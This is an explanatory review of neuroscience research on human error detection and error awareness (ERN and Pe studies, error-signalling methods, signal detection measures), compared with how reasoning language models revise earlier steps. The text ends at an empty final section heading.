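# Error Awareness and Implicit Error Detection in Humans, and the Comparison with Backtracking in AI Models

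## What is the difference between detecting an error and being aware of it?

Error detection is the ability of a person or a machine to tell its own wrong responses from its right ones. Error awareness is narrower. Psychologists use the term for people knowing that they have made a mistake, which in practice means that they report it. Cognitive neuroscientists have studied how the two relate since the 1990s, mostly by recording electrical activity from the scalp while volunteers rush through simple tasks and make some mistakes. A similar question has since come up about language models (AI systems that produce text), because those that reason at length before answering often go back and revise their earlier steps.

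A skilled typist can hit a wrong key and press backspace before noticing the mistake. If asked a moment later whether they made a mistake, the typist may well say no. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, looked for such cases among nearly 15,000 typing errors. A language model working on a sum can write "wait, that is wrong", drop its last step and calculate it again. Is the model like the typist, who corrected the mistake before knowing about it, or like a person who knows they made one?

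When a language model writes that it has made a mistake, the wording is weak evidence that it is aware of the mistake, because models learn from text in which people write such things when they are aware of theirs. A model could learn the phrase, and even the useful habit of recalculating after it, without acquiring whatever leads people to write it.

Some definitions of backtracking assume that the model is aware of its error. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes backtracking as the case where a model "recognises that something it said or computed is wrong" and changes direction. However, the paper identifies backtracking from the text alone. It counts "I made a mistake" and "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", but not a "however" with no admission of error. This method counts phrases and does not establish that the model recognised anything. A plainer definition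 of backtracking is abandoning an earlier step or answer and taking another course. Words such as "wait" or "actually", which often open a reconsideration, can then be called revision markers, and what they do inside a model is a separate question.

### Four things that can come apart

In everyday speech, "noticing a mistake" covers at least four things: registering the error, correcting it, reporting it, and experiencing it as an error. One phrase is enough because the four usually happen together in people.

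A system registers an error if its internal state or behaviour differs between its wrong responses and its right ones. A brain potential that grows after errors is enough, and so is a tendency to slow down after them. If the system registers its errors but does not report them, that is implicit error detection. For example, *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes experiments by Logan and Crump in which a computer sometimes displayed an error that the typist had not made, and sometimes corrected one that the typist had made. The typists' reports matched what was on the screen, but they slowed down only after errors they had really made.

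Correcting an error seems to require registering it first. It may not. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *An electrophysiological signal that precisely tracks the emergence of error awareness*, note that people told to press the right key after a wrong one sometimes do so within 40 milliseconds. One explanation is that both responses were already on their way, the wrong one arrived first, and the right one simply came in late. On that account nothing ever compared the response with the correct one, and yet an observer sees a mistake and a repair. Models produce something that looks related: *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the name "hidden self-correction" for a right final answer that follows reasoning in which the error still stands. The broader term for a mistake put right later, with no words saying that there was a mistake, is unacknowledged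 correction. (The reverse also happens, of course. Anyone who has spotted a typo just after sending a letter has registered an error without being able to correct it.)

Reporting an error means telling someone about it, by a key press or in words. People can fail to report an error because they never registered it, ran out of time, misread the instructions or were not sure enough to commit themselves. They can also report errors they did not make. Similarly, a model's stated confidence may not match what researchers can read from its internals, so *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separately measures the internal signal, the stated confidence and whether the model can fix the answer.

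Nobody has a direct measure of the felt sense of having got something wrong, so researchers infer it from reports. As Pinet and Nozari acknowledge, this inference assumes that a deliberate judgment about one's own performance requires consciousness, so information that cannot support such a judgment counts as inaccessible to consciousness. This seems a fair working rule for humans, but it is much less obvious that it applies to a system that learned the vocabulary of judgment from human writing. In the experimental literature, "error awareness" therefore strictly means that a person reported the error. Concluding that the person consciously experienced it requires a separate argument.

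### Reading an error from the scalp

Most of the human evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The brain's response to a single event is hard to see because it is small compared with the signals from other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements. Researchers therefore take the stretch of recording around each of many key presses, align the stretches at the moment of the press, and average them. If each stretch is the same signal plus independent random noise, averaging keeps the signal, while the typical size of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred trials reduce it to a tenth. The resulting curve is called an event-related potential.

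Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) used a typical procedure in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*. They recorded from 61 electrodes, removed components that reflected blinks and eye movements, and kept the signal from half a second before each response to one second after it. They then used a short window just before the response as the baseline.

The averaging assumes that the signal arrives at the same delay every time, which matters for awareness in particular. If a person realises the mistake after 300 milliseconds on one trial and after 600 on the next, the two responses average into a low, wide hump when they are lined up on the wrong key press. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) warn in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that patients who merely take longer, or more variable times, to realise their errors could therefore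 appear to have a weaker brain response than healthy people.

Two features stand out when researchers average scalp voltage across the trials on which people responded wrongly. The first is the error-related negativity (ERN), a sharp shift towards negative voltage over the front and centre of the scalp. It begins at about the same time as the response (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) and peaks within about 100 milliseconds, though Hajcak (2012), in *What We've Learned From Mistakes*, puts the peak at 50. The ERN seems to come from the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The second feature is the error positivity (Pe), a slower rise in voltage that occurs some 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is largest over the centre and back of the scalp.

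Two groups described the negativity independently around 1990. Michael Falkenstein and colleagues in Dortmund called it the error negativity (Ne). William Gehring and colleagues in the United States called it the error-related negativity (ERN), which became the more common name, though many papers still write "Ne/ERN". Gehring's group published its fuller account in 1993 as *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*. Natalia Bekhtereva had already written of an "error detector" in the brain in 1968. Falkenstein's group also described the Pe, in papers that Murphy and colleagues date to 1991 and 1995.

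Researchers today usually interpret the ERN as an early error signal and the Pe as reflecting the later emergence of awareness. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) restates this view before testing part of it. The waveforms alone do not show that this view is right, so researchers need an independent way to tell which errors a person was aware of.

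### Sorting errors by what people report

The independent way to establish whether people were aware of an error is to ask them. Klein and colleagues observe that every study of error awareness requires participants to signal their errors, and that only these signals let researchers separate aware errors from unaware ones. This method, called error signalling, has two main versions.

Murphy and colleagues gave participants a separate button for reporting errors. Participants saw colour words one at a time and pressed button A whenever the word and the colour of its letters differed. They had to withhold the press if the two matched or if the same word appeared twice in a row. Pressing A for "red" in red letters, for example, was an error, and participants were supposed to press button B as soon as they noticed a mistake. The study classed errors followed by a B press as aware and all others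 as unaware. Words appeared every two seconds, which left little time to reconsider a response.

In the second version, participants report after every response whether it was right. In Kirschner and colleagues' task, participants judged whether a number was smaller or larger than 55, but had to press a third button for 49, 62, and any number that repeated the one before. Out of habit, a participant might press "larger" for 62, which was wrong. After each response, the screen went blank for half a second, then a question mark appeared, and the participant had 1.2 seconds to press one key for "I was right" or another for "I was wrong". A participant who pressed "larger" for 62 and then "I was right" had made an unaware error.

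Both ways of asking people to report their errors have a weakness. With an error button, people do nothing by default, so a missing press can mean that they noticed nothing, half noticed, or were too slow. Kirschner and colleagues cite the concern that this biases people against signalling, so that some errors they had an inkling of are counted as "unaware". Asking for a verdict on every trial removes that default, but because of the enforced pause before the question, the answer no longer shows when the person noticed the error, which Murphy and colleagues could measure with their fast button press.

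They asked people to signal errors rather than correct them because a correcting key press may be a response that was already under way and arrived late. The signalling key belonged to no stimulus in the task, so a person had no reason to press it unless they believed their last response was wrong.

Wessel (2012), in *Error awareness and the error-related negativity*, reviewed a decade of conflicting findings on whether the ERN depends on awareness, and traced the conflict to differences in design and analysis, specifically in how studies quantified awareness. Sorting errors into aware and unaware may also be too coarse. Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013), in *Editorial for E-Book*, list among the open questions whether aware and unaware errors lie on a continuum and differ only in how much evidence has accumulated.

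### What a language model does when it writes

Researchers can read a language model's internal activity far more completely than anyone can read a brain's. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. To choose the next token, the model turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of processing layers. At each layer, an operation called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, using weights the model computes for each new text. The model then uses the final list at the last position to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

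In the standard setup, a model can't delete a wrong step the way a typist can delete a wrong letter. It can only add more text, and everything it has already written, including the mistake, remains part of the input for whatever it writes next.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding correct final answers. The model's computation produces the chain of thought, but the chain does not necessarily describe that computation accurately.

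The lists of numbers are the hidden states, one for each layer and position. Researchers use them in two main ways. The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. To build one for errors, researchers collect many solutions, mark each as right or wrong, and fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers is high for wrong solutions and low for right ones. They then test the weights on solutions not used in the fitting. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this type of probe on hidden states from the middle of a chain of thought.

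A successful probe shows that a classifier can read the information, but not that the model uses it. Hard problems also produce more errors, so a probe that has only learned to detect difficulty will predict errors fairly well without detecting anything about the particular mistake.

Researchers use steering to test what causes a model's behaviour. They add a chosen direction (a list of numbers as long as the hidden state) to the model's hidden states while it runs, and observe what changes. They often choose the direction by averaging the hidden states from wrong cases and from right cases separately, then subtracting one average from the other. If adding this direction makes the model go back over its work more often, the direction has some influence on that behaviour. In a related technique, activation patching, researchers copy hidden states from one run into another. The human experiments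 described above only make recordings and include no comparable intervention.

### Measuring how well errors stand out

Suppose a participant flags 80% of their errors and wrongly flags 5% of their correct responses. The 80% alone is not enough to judge their performance, because someone who flagged every response would score 100%. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well the person distinguishes errors from correct responses and how readily they say "error".

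The theory supposes that each response leaves behind some amount of internal evidence that it was wrong. The evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the curve for real errors sits higher than the curve for correct responses. The person says "error" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d' (say "d-prime"), and the criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. With H for the share of errors flagged and F for the share of correct responses flagged:

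d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 5% becomes about −1.64. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives this form of d', and *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* gives the formula for c. For the invented participant, d' is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and the criterion is about 0.4. A d' of zero would mean that the flags were unrelated to the errors. A criterion above zero means some reluctance to say "error".

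If the same person keeps a d' of 2.5 but becomes more cautious, with a criterion of 1.2, they will flag only about 52% of their errors and fewer than 1% of their correct responses. Nearly half of the errors now count as "unaware", up from a fifth, although the evidence inside the person has not changed. A count of unaware errors is therefore hard to interpret without the criterion. At the extreme, one typist in Pinet and Nozari's study never reported an error, which gave a d' of zero and a criterion of 2.82. They sensibly excluded him, since a person who always answers "no" reveals nothing about what he registered.

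Probes output a score rather than a yes or no, and the usual measure for scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct response, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the bell curves in the invented example held exactly, its AUROC would be about 0.96.

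Fleming and Lau caution that when people judge their own accuracy, the internal evidence does not follow two bell curves of equal width, so d' can still shift with a person's readiness to report, and AUROC is safer. They also caution that AUROC depends on how well people do the task itself, so the same person will seem better at judging their own answers on an easy task than on a hard one. This problem also affects comparisons between humans and models, since their tasks are so different. A simpler problem is that a d' computed from a participant's key presses measures reporting, while a probe's AUROC measures what a researcher's classifier can extract from hidden states, which is closer to registering.

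## Does the brain register errors that people do not notice?

Researchers had been recording the ERN for about ten years before anyone checked whether it also follows errors that people fail to notice. This was hard to test because most experiments used key presses, and people usually know when they have pressed the wrong key. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues used eye movements instead in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (2001), because people often look in the wrong direction without realising it.

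### Looking the wrong way

Fifteen students in Amsterdam did an antisaccade task (a saccade is a quick jump of the eyes). A white circle flashed on one side of the screen, and the students had to look at the opposite side as fast as they could. Sudden flashes attract the eyes, so people often glance at the circle before looking to the correct side. One second after the flash, a cross appeared where the students should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar only if they thought they had looked towards the circle.

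The students looked the wrong way on nearly 19% of trials and reported about two in five of those errors. The ERN followed both reported and unreported errors, peaking about 80 milliseconds after the eyes started to move. Its size did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.28, meaning a difference at least this large would occur 28% of the time if there were no real difference). The Pe was much larger after reported errors. The students' next correct movement also started later after a reported error, at 349 milliseconds compared with an overall average of 323. They did not slow down after an unreported error, when the next correct movement started at 321 milliseconds.

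After about 97% of the errors, noticed or not, the students' eyes then moved to the correct side. This matters for interpreting the ERN because it means the students knew where they should be looking. Their brains had also issued the command for the wrong movement, so they had both pieces of information needed to detect the error. The students still noticed fewer than half of their errors.

O'Connell, Dockree and colleagues (2007), in *The role of cingulate cortex in the detection of errors*, got the same result with hand movements. Participants did a version of the colour-word task that Murphy and colleagues later used. They had to hold back if a word repeated or did not match its ink, and press a second button after a wrong press. Nineteen people took part, and the brain analysis covered the twelve who made at least twenty errors of each kind. Correct presses often produce a small negative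 wave, which averaged −1.9 microvolts here. The ERN was larger than this after both aware errors (−2.7) and unaware errors (−2.9). The Pe averaged 4.9 microvolts after aware errors, but only 0.5 after unaware errors and 0.1 after correct presses.

The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which increases with sweating. It rose clearly after aware errors and much less after unaware ones, which suggests that people who did not press the second button had failed to notice the error, not just failed to report it.

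Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies, including some of their own, that repeated the finding of equal ERNs for noticed and unnoticed errors. One, from 2007, was another antisaccade experiment, in which participants rated their accuracy after every trial. According to *Error awareness and the insula*, researchers long assumed that the ERN followed every error and that awareness did not affect it.

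### When the ERN follows what people believe

Scheffers and Coles had already published a contrary result in 2000, which Nieuwenhuis and colleagues discuss at length. Participants had to identify a target letter, H or S, surrounded by distracting letters. The experimenters lowered the contrast so that people were often unsure which letter they had seen, and asked them to rate each response on a five-point scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". The size of the ERN varied with these ratings rather than with actual accuracy. It was large after correct responses that people were sure were wrong, and small after errors that they were sure were right.

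Nieuwenhuis and colleagues did not find this surprising. Someone who misreads a faint H as an S and presses the key for S has responded correctly to the letter they thought they saw. Nothing in their brain conflicts with the response, so there is no basis for either an ERN or awareness of the error. Psychologists call this a mistake, like misspelling a word you have never seen before. In a slip, such as mistyping your own name, the person had the information needed to respond correctly but did something else. Only slips can show whether the brain detects errors that the person misses, because the brain cannot detect an error without some information about the right answer.

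Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, tested error detection using digits that people often could not see. Each digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a ring of letters appeared 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. The shorter the delay, the better the letters hid the digit. Participants pressed a key to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5. They then reported whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was right, guessing if they had to.

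With the same delay, people saw the digit on some trials and not on others, so the experimenters could compare seen and unseen trials without changing the display. In both experiments, each with thirteen participants in the analysis, errors produced an ERN only when the person had seen the digit. The ERN changed abruptly between seen and unseen trials rather than declining gradually as the digits became harder to see.

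This does not seem to overturn the antisaccade result. Charles and colleagues point out that people can miss an error because they do not notice what they did, cannot work out the right response, or never saw the stimulus. The first reason applies to the antisaccade errors and the last to the hidden digits. *The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness*, a short retrospective on the research, suggests that the ERN reflects a comparison between an unconscious representation of the action under way and a conscious representation of the intended one. If so, an unseen digit should produce no ERN, because the person forms no conscious intention to compare with the action, but even an unnoticed glance in the wrong direction should produce one.

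When participants had not seen the hidden digit, no ERN appeared, but their guesses about whether they had made an error were still better than chance. Charles and colleagues interpret this as an unconscious statistical estimate of confidence, not as detection of the individual error, which would be a stronger ability. If a faint signal leaves some trace, the brain can treat a very weak trace as a reason to guess "error" without working out the right answer.

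### Why the studies disagree

Unseen stimuli do not explain all the conflicting results. Shalgi and Deouell list six studies in which the ERN was larger after aware errors than after unaware ones, and three more that fit this pattern but did not compare the two directly. At least one of these used antisaccades, the same task that produced the original finding.

Wessel's 2012 review compared thirteen studies to find out why some found an ERN difference between noticed and unnoticed errors and others did not. One possible reason was stimulus quality, since blurred or hidden stimuli cause mistakes as well as slips. Another was error correction, since Steinhauser and Yeung had proposed that the ERN reflects a fast, automatic correction of the error. Wessel concluded that neither could explain which studies found a difference. Wessel also considered whether error buttons and short time limits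 had made people too cautious in reporting errors, but Shalgi and Deouell note that the two groups of studies did not differ systematically in design and that their participants reported similar shares of their errors.

The remaining possible explanation was low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Experiments on error awareness tend to have this problem. They often have only a dozen or so participants, who may make few unaware errors, so the average ERN for those errors is noisy. Several studies that reported no difference had measured a slightly larger ERN after aware errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

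Shalgi and Deouell doubt that low statistical power fully explains why most of these studies found no difference in the ERN between aware and unaware errors. In the experiment by O'Connell and colleagues, for example, the ERN was slightly larger after *unaware* errors. More importantly, most of the studies found that the ERN after unaware errors was significantly larger than the wave after correct responses, and low power cannot explain a difference that an experiment did detect.

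### Larger samples in the brain scanner

Researchers have tested the power explanation more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They focus on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), especially its upper part, the dorsal ACC, where most researchers locate the source of the ERN. Early fMRI studies found that this area was about equally active after aware and unaware errors, which agrees with the ERN experiments.

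Orr and Hester (2012), in *Error-related anterior cingulate cortex activity and the prediction of conscious error awareness*, combined data from three of their group's studies, all using versions of the colour-word task. Across the 56 participants, the dorsal ACC was significantly more active after aware errors than after unaware ones. The original study with 27 participants had found this difference, but the two with 13 and 16 participants had not.

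The group then studied a much larger sample of 402 people doing a simplified version of the task (Dali, Brosnan and colleagues, 2022, *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*). Aware errors produced more activity than unaware ones in seventeen areas, including the ACC. The group concludes that low statistical power probably explains the earlier disagreements.

This seems right for the imaging results, which come from a large sample of 402 people. It is less clear what they imply for the ERN. The scanner recorded one image every 2.46 seconds, and the ERN is over within a fraction of a second. Each image therefore combines brain activity from the first 100 milliseconds with everything that came afterwards, including activity from when the person realised the mistake. The ACC could be more active after aware errors simply because people react to having noticed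 them.

The location is also a reason for doubt. The centre of the ACC area that Dali and colleagues found is several centimetres in front of and below the spot where O'Connell and colleagues placed the source of the ERN. It is in the rostral ACC, the front part, which other researchers have proposed as a source of the Pe. This area may not be necessary for reporting errors, because *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* found that people with damage to the rostral ACC could still signal their errors.

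The participants' reaction times may also indicate that the brain registers unaware errors. In both fMRI analyses, people slowed down after errors that they had not reported. Dali and colleagues found that, three responses after an error, people were slower by an average of 19 milliseconds if they had been unaware of the error and 6 milliseconds if they had been aware of it. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found the reverse with eye movements.

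Dali and colleagues prefer to explain the slowing by anticipation. A participant who doesn't notice a trial on which they should have held back will think the next such trial is overdue, and may slow down because they expect it. Orr and Hester had tested a very similar explanation. They looked at ordinary trials that came equally long after the last hold-back trial the person had noticed, and found no slowing. This result somewhat favours implicit detection, but the task is poorly suited to measuring slowing because people who notice an error have to switch to a different button on the next trial.

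### Betting on having made an error

The most serious challenge to the original finding concerns what counts as an unaware error. Shalgi and Deouell argue that in many errors classed as unaware, the person has some sense of having gone wrong, but not enough to report it. If these errors produce an ERN, the average for "unaware" errors will contain an ERN even if errors that the person missed completely produce none.

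The antisaccade data are consistent with people being partly aware of some errors they did not report. The students reported about 40% of their errors and wrongly reported about 2% of their correct movements as errors. If those averages were one person's scores, d' would be about 1.8 and the criterion about 1.2, which would mean a strong reluctance to report errors. People who had no idea about most of their errors would produce the same numbers, but Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their yes-or-no reports were too crude to separate full unawareness from partial awareness.

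Shalgi and Deouell therefore had participants make a quick choice, judge whether it was right, and bet money on that judgment. A low bet shows that the person doubted their judgment, whatever their threshold for reporting errors. A high bet on "I was right" after an error shows that the person was confident they hadn't made one, and these cases matter most.

When people made an error but were sure they had responded correctly, the ERN was significantly smaller than after errors they confidently reported, and about the same size as the small wave after correct responses they were sure of. When people were unsure and bet low, the wave was intermediate in size, whether the response was correct, a reported error or an unreported one. On this evidence, the ERN varies with how sure people are that they have made an error, and disappears when they are sure that they haven't. Shalgi and Deouell conclude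 that there is no clear electrical evidence for unconscious error processing.

Doubtful errors can explain why the earlier studies found some ERN after unaware errors, but not why it was as large as after aware ones. Suppose that correct responses produce a wave of −2 microvolts, reported errors −3, and doubtful errors −2.5. If half of the unreported errors were doubtful and the person missed the other half completely, at −2, the unreported errors would average −2.25, only a quarter of the way from correct responses to reported errors. Even if all of them were doubtful, the average would get only halfway. The explanation therefore also needs low statistical power, which Shalgi and Deouell thought insufficient by itself. Together, the two explain the earlier results quite well, because doubtful errors produce a moderate ERN that small samples fail to distinguish from a full one.

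The Pe provides a rough check on whether people half noticed many of the errors they did not report. If they did, and if partial awareness is enough to produce a Pe, those errors should have produced some Pe. In the antisaccade experiment, a small Pe remained after unreported errors, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggested that partial awareness was responsible. In the colour-word experiment of O'Connell and colleagues, however, the Pe was no larger after unreported errors than after correct presses. Partial awareness therefore looks like a good explanation for the antisaccade result but a less convincing one for the colour-word result.

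There are also two problems with treating the wagering result as proof that completely missed errors produce no ERN. First, "about the same size as after correct responses" is a finding of no difference, so it is open to the same objection about statistical power as the earlier studies. Second, people who misread the stimulus can be confident and wrong. A participant who blinked at the wrong moment and responded to what they thought they saw might well bet high on having been right. That would be a mistake rather than a slip, and nobody would expect an ERN, as with the faint letters of Scheffers and Coles. Shalgi and Deouell used clearly visible objects, which makes misreading less likely, but any misreadings that did occur would tend to be among the errors on which participants bet high.

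Steinhauser and Yeung tested the role of caution in another way. Participants judged brightness and then reported whether they had been right, and payments encouraged them either to report an error only when very sure or to report it more freely. When they were cautious, the ERN was larger after reported errors than after unreported ones, as Shalgi and Deouell would expect. But the ERN after reported errors was no larger in the cautious condition than in the other, although it should have been, since cautious participants were reporting only the clearest cases. Shalgi and Deouell say they find this hard to reconcile with their own result.

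### A smaller ERN is still an ERN

The brain could detect errors unconsciously even if the ERN is smaller after unnoticed errors than after noticed ones. If the ERN after unnoticed errors is still larger than the wave after correct responses, the brain distinguishes those errors from correct responses, however weakly.

In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) asked 31 participants to do the colour-word task and judge each of their responses as right or wrong. In the unfiltered recordings, the ERN was about the same after aware and unaware errors. The researchers then filtered the recordings to keep only theta activity, slow rhythms of four to eight cycles per second that contribute much of the ERN. In the filtered recordings, the ERN was larger after aware errors than after unaware ones, but it was still larger after unaware errors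 than after correct responses.

| Average voltage (microvolts) | Aware errors | Unaware errors | Correct responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERN, O'Connell and colleagues | −2.7 | −2.9 | −1.9 |
| ERN, Wang and colleagues | −1.3 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| ERN in theta activity only, Wang and colleagues | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Pe, O'Connell and colleagues | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pe, Wang and colleagues | 3.8 | −0.7 | −3.6 |

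The two laboratories measured these waves differently, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the theta row, the value for unaware errors exceeds the value for correct responses by about half as much as the value for aware errors does. Aware and unaware errors differed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If that is the true size of the difference, an experiment with twelve people, like O'Connell and colleagues', would detect it only about one time in four, so a series of small studies could easily have reported no difference.

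The theta difference between aware and unaware errors is not very secure. It was only just significant (p = 0.03), and filtering for faster rhythms showed no such difference. The gap between unaware errors and correct responses is more solid, because it appeared in the unfiltered recordings and in all three frequency bands. But in this task, errors happen only when people should have held back, and correct presses only when they should have pressed, so part of the gap could be a response to the kind of word on the screen rather than to the error. The antisaccade task is better in this respect because the instruction is the same whether people look the right way or the wrong way.

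Wang and colleagues also found a larger Pe after unaware errors than after correct responses, so participants may have had doubts about some of these errors too. They had to answer "right" or "wrong", and someone who was 40% sure they had made an error would presumably answer "right".

### Unrelated to awareness, or possible without it?

The early experiments seemed to support both the claim that the ERN is unrelated to awareness and the claim that it can occur without awareness. Much of the dispute comes from treating these claims as the same. Evidence that the ERN grows with awareness counts against the first claim, but a smaller ERN could still occur without awareness.

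The ERN is probably related to awareness. The bets, the ratings of Scheffers and Coles and the theta recordings all support this, as does an experiment by Hughes and Yeung, which Wang and colleagues cite. The experiment found no average difference in the ERN between aware and unaware errors, but on individual trials the ERN was larger the more strongly people perceived their error. Wessel, and Shalgi and Deouell after him, suggest that the ERN is an early ingredient of awareness, which later information from the senses and the body can add to. If so, an ERN could make awareness more likely without guaranteeing it. Whether awareness ever develops without an ERN, as Dumsky and colleagues report, is a separate question.

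The error-related negativity (ERN) can occur without awareness in the sense most experiments use, which is that the person does not report the error. Several laboratories have found an ERN after unreported errors, with both eye movements and key presses. There is much less evidence that it occurs when the person has no inkling of the error, and people's bets on whether they had erred suggest that it may be absent in that case. The antisaccade task would be a good place to try the bets again, because a corrective eye movement shows that the person knew where to look. A full-sized ERN after a corrected glance that someone confidently bet they had not made would be strong evidence that the brain can register an error the person is completely unaware of.

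## Which brain signal goes with awareness of an error?

The Pe follows people's reports of their errors much more closely than the ERN does, as the eye-movement and colour-word experiments showed. These experiments don't settle whether the Pe is part of how people come to notice an error or a reaction to having noticed one.

### Noticing an error as a decision

The leading account treats noticing an error as a decision, like deciding whether you heard a faint sound. After a response, the brain keeps gathering evidence that the response was wrong. This evidence can come from further processing of the stimulus, from the sight and feel of the movement, or from bodily changes such as a slowing heart. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the person becomes aware of the error and can report it. On this account, the size of the Pe reflects how much evidence has accumulated. Desender, Ridderinkhof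 and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that the Pe reflects the accumulation process itself.

The brightness experiment in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2010) was designed to test whether a brain signal reflects the amount of evidence for an error or only the decision that one occurred. Suppose a person makes ten errors, with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of evidence. With a threshold of 3, the person reports eight errors, which average 6.5 units. A more cautious person with a threshold of 7 reports only four, which average 8.5. The average over all ten errors is 5.5 either way. If the signal reflects the evidence, it should therefore be larger after reported errors when people are cautious, but its average over all errors should not change. If it reflects only the decision, it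 should be the same size after every reported error, and its average over all errors should be smaller when people are cautious, because they report fewer.

Sixteen participants saw two boxes of random black and white pixels for 160 milliseconds and pressed a key to say which was brighter. Half a second later the word "error?" appeared, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had been wrong. In one half of the experiment they lost 10 points for reporting an error they had not made and 2 for missing a real one. In the other half the penalties were reversed. Each point was worth a penny.

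| | Cautious reporting | Free reporting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors reported | 43.3% | 82.1% |
| Correct responses reported as errors | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Criterion | 1.02 | −0.07 |
| d' | 1.66 | 1.82 |
| Pe after reported errors (microvolts) | 4.64 | 1.43 |
| Pe after all errors (microvolts) | 2.46 | 0.97 |

The penalties changed how readily people reported errors but had little effect on how well they recognised them. After reported errors, the Pe was more than three times as large when people were cautious about reporting, as expected if it reflects the evidence that an error occurred. Participants whose criterion for reporting shifted most also tended to show the largest change in the Pe (a correlation of 0.64). The ERN hardly changed in either comparison, so it did not seem to track either the evidence or the decision to report an error.

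The last row of the table fits the account less well. The Pe averaged over all errors should have been the same in both halves, but it was 1.5 microvolts larger when people were cautious. Steinhauser and Yeung confirmed that the increase after reported errors, 3.2 microvolts, was reliably greater than this general increase. But the general increase is nearly half as large, so the penalties must have affected the Pe in some way besides changing which errors people reported.

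They also trained a classifier on the scalp recordings to tell errors from correct responses, much as researchers train probes on language models. Its output for single trials, taken from the time of the Pe, separated reported errors from missed ones with an AUROC of 0.62, which is better than chance but too weak to tell reliably whether someone was aware of a particular error. The classifier's outputs from the time of the ERN and the time of the Pe shared only about 15% of their variation across trials.

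The Pe may reflect evidence about more than the last response. Löschner and Steinhauser (2025), in *Right but Still Lousy*, had 24 people play a two-step version of rock, paper, scissors. Players first chose between a pair of gestures that allowed a win and a pair that allowed at best a draw, then picked one gesture from their pair. Players who chose the worse pair could still respond correctly at the second step by securing the draw. This correct response produced a Pe, and a classifier trained to recognise that Pe also recognised the Pe after ordinary errors. The Pe therefore seems to reflect a judgment that things have turned out badly, usually but not always because the person has just pressed the wrong key.

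### Knowing that a response is wrong without knowing the right one

Most theories assume that the ERN depends on a comparison with the correct response. If so, hiding the correct response should remove the ERN. This is hard to test because people usually can't detect an error without knowing what they should have done.

Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2018), in *Errors can elicit an error positivity*, avoided this problem. Participants saw a target letter with identical distractor letters on both sides, and pressed one of three keys to identify the target. They knew that the target and the distractors always belonged to different keys. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the target, so participants could not know which key was right. But if they pressed the distractors' key, they could work out that they had made an error. These errors produced a clear Pe and no ERN.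 A pattern analysis also indicated that this Pe relied on the same brain activity as the Pe after errors with a visible target.

However, nobody asked these participants whether they had noticed their errors, so the experiment showed that a Pe can occur without an ERN, but not that awareness can. Dumsky and colleagues added this question, and their 33 participants answered it after each response by pressing a key for "correct", "error" or "unsure". A pattern covered the target after 133 or 250 milliseconds, or replaced it from the start. When there was no target, 21 participants reported more than 40% of the errors they could have detected. The main analysis covers only these 21 good detectors.

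When no target appeared, the good detectors pressed the distractors' key on 31.4% of trials and reported 81.6% of these errors, about the same as the 84.0% they reported when the target had been visible. When they pressed either of the other two keys, which might have been right as far as they knew, they answered "unsure" 93% of the time. They seem to have understood very well when they could judge their own responses.

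The brain recordings matched the earlier experiment. In the time window of the ERN, the signal after reported errors without a target differed from the signal after correct responses by only −0.08 microvolts (p = 0.75). The Pe after these errors was 2.43 microvolts, close to the 2.75 after the same kind of error with a visible target. So participants reported their errors and showed a normal Pe without a measurable ERN.

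### How secure is the missing ERN?

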